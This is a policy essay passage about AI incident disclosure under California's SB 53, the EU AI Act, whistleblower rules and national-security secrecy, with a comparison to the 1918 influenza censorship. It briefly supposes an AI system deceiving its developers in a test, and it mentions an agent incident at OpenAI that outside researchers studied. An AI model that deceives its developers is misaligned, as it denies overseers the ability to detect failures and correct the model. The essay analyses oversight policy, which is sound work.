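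Lawmakers had narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, they changed the definition of some kinds of incident to include only those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models that companies use internally. The state now receives confidential summaries instead.

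National security is one of the law's grounds for withholding information. A developer may black out parts of the safety documents it publishes where necessary to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Officials must also consider national security before passing an incident report to the legislature or the federal government.

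The public cannot request these reports under the state's public records act. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that omits company names and anything that would compromise national security. So even if SB 53 had covered the July attack, OpenAI could have met its duty to report without telling the public anything. People learned of the attack quickly because the victim announced it.

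Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption doesn't cover a commercial model that fails in a company's own test. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but a government could avoid these rules by moving the work into a purely military project.

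According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to a regulator or their employer. The law firm does not mention people who go to a newspaper. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections. Employees' reports to the state, like the incident reports, are exempt from the public records act.

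The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI when Mission Local published its article in September. In late July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced a bill that would make companies report incidents within 15 days. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a dangerous system after consulting the director of national intelligence. National security would then be a reason to collect bad news, as it was for the US Army's influenza research in the 1940s, but security officials might not share that news with the public.

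In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors (2026), argued that the state should ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The paper treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The law relies on companies to disclose what they know, because they have much of the expertise, and lets the state check their claims. Both the companies and the state want people with that expertise. Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the Office of Emergency Services.

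### Warnings made in public

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies publicly called for slower development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". That September, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over the risks, seven months after the company's lead safeguards researcher left.

In early September, three state lawmakers who had written AI safety laws also urged the companies to negotiate a common pace of development, with outsiders checking that they kept to it (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). One of them was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and was then running for Congress with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees.

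This is good evidence that Americans could say publicly that AI was dangerous, even during a race with China, but weaker evidence that an employee could describe a particular failure in an unreleased system. A letter with 1,000 signatures can call for caution without revealing secrets, but a useful warning may need to name the model, the test and what went wrong.

### Where the comparison with 1918 holds and where it fails

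The troopships are probably the closest parallel. If an American company stopped training a model, an official could repeat General March's warning that a pause would encourage the enemy, this time about China. As with the ships, that is an argument against a complete halt, but a much weaker one against reporting a failure or delaying one risky test.

The parallel with press censorship is poor. No censor read the stories about OpenAI before publication, and Reuters reported two incidents that the public had not known about. American newspapers had no general censor in 1918 either, but their journalists faced the Sedition Act, and nothing like it threatened a journalist who criticised an AI company in 2026.

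Evidence about influenza was also much harder to control. Every town had doctors, undertakers and death records, so historians could count the dead even where officials had said little. Even the KGB could not remove every trace of the deaths at Sverdlovsk. But most of the evidence about a failed AI test is on the developer's own computers. METR and Redwood could study the July attack in detail only because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of its agents' actions and reasoning.

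In 1918 false reassurance did not last long, because people could see their neighbours dying. People outside an AI company do not see its system deceive developers in a test, so false reassurance could last for years. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer who reassured the public as Krusen did, and sincerely believed it, might well be within the law.

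If a government persuaded a company to hide a failure from China, outsiders would probably not hear of it, so the lack of a known case in 2026 proves little. SB 53 may eventually provide better evidence, because a developer that redacts part of a safety document must keep the full text for five years. An investigator who obtained that text could check whether the redacted lines would have helped China or only embarrassed the company.
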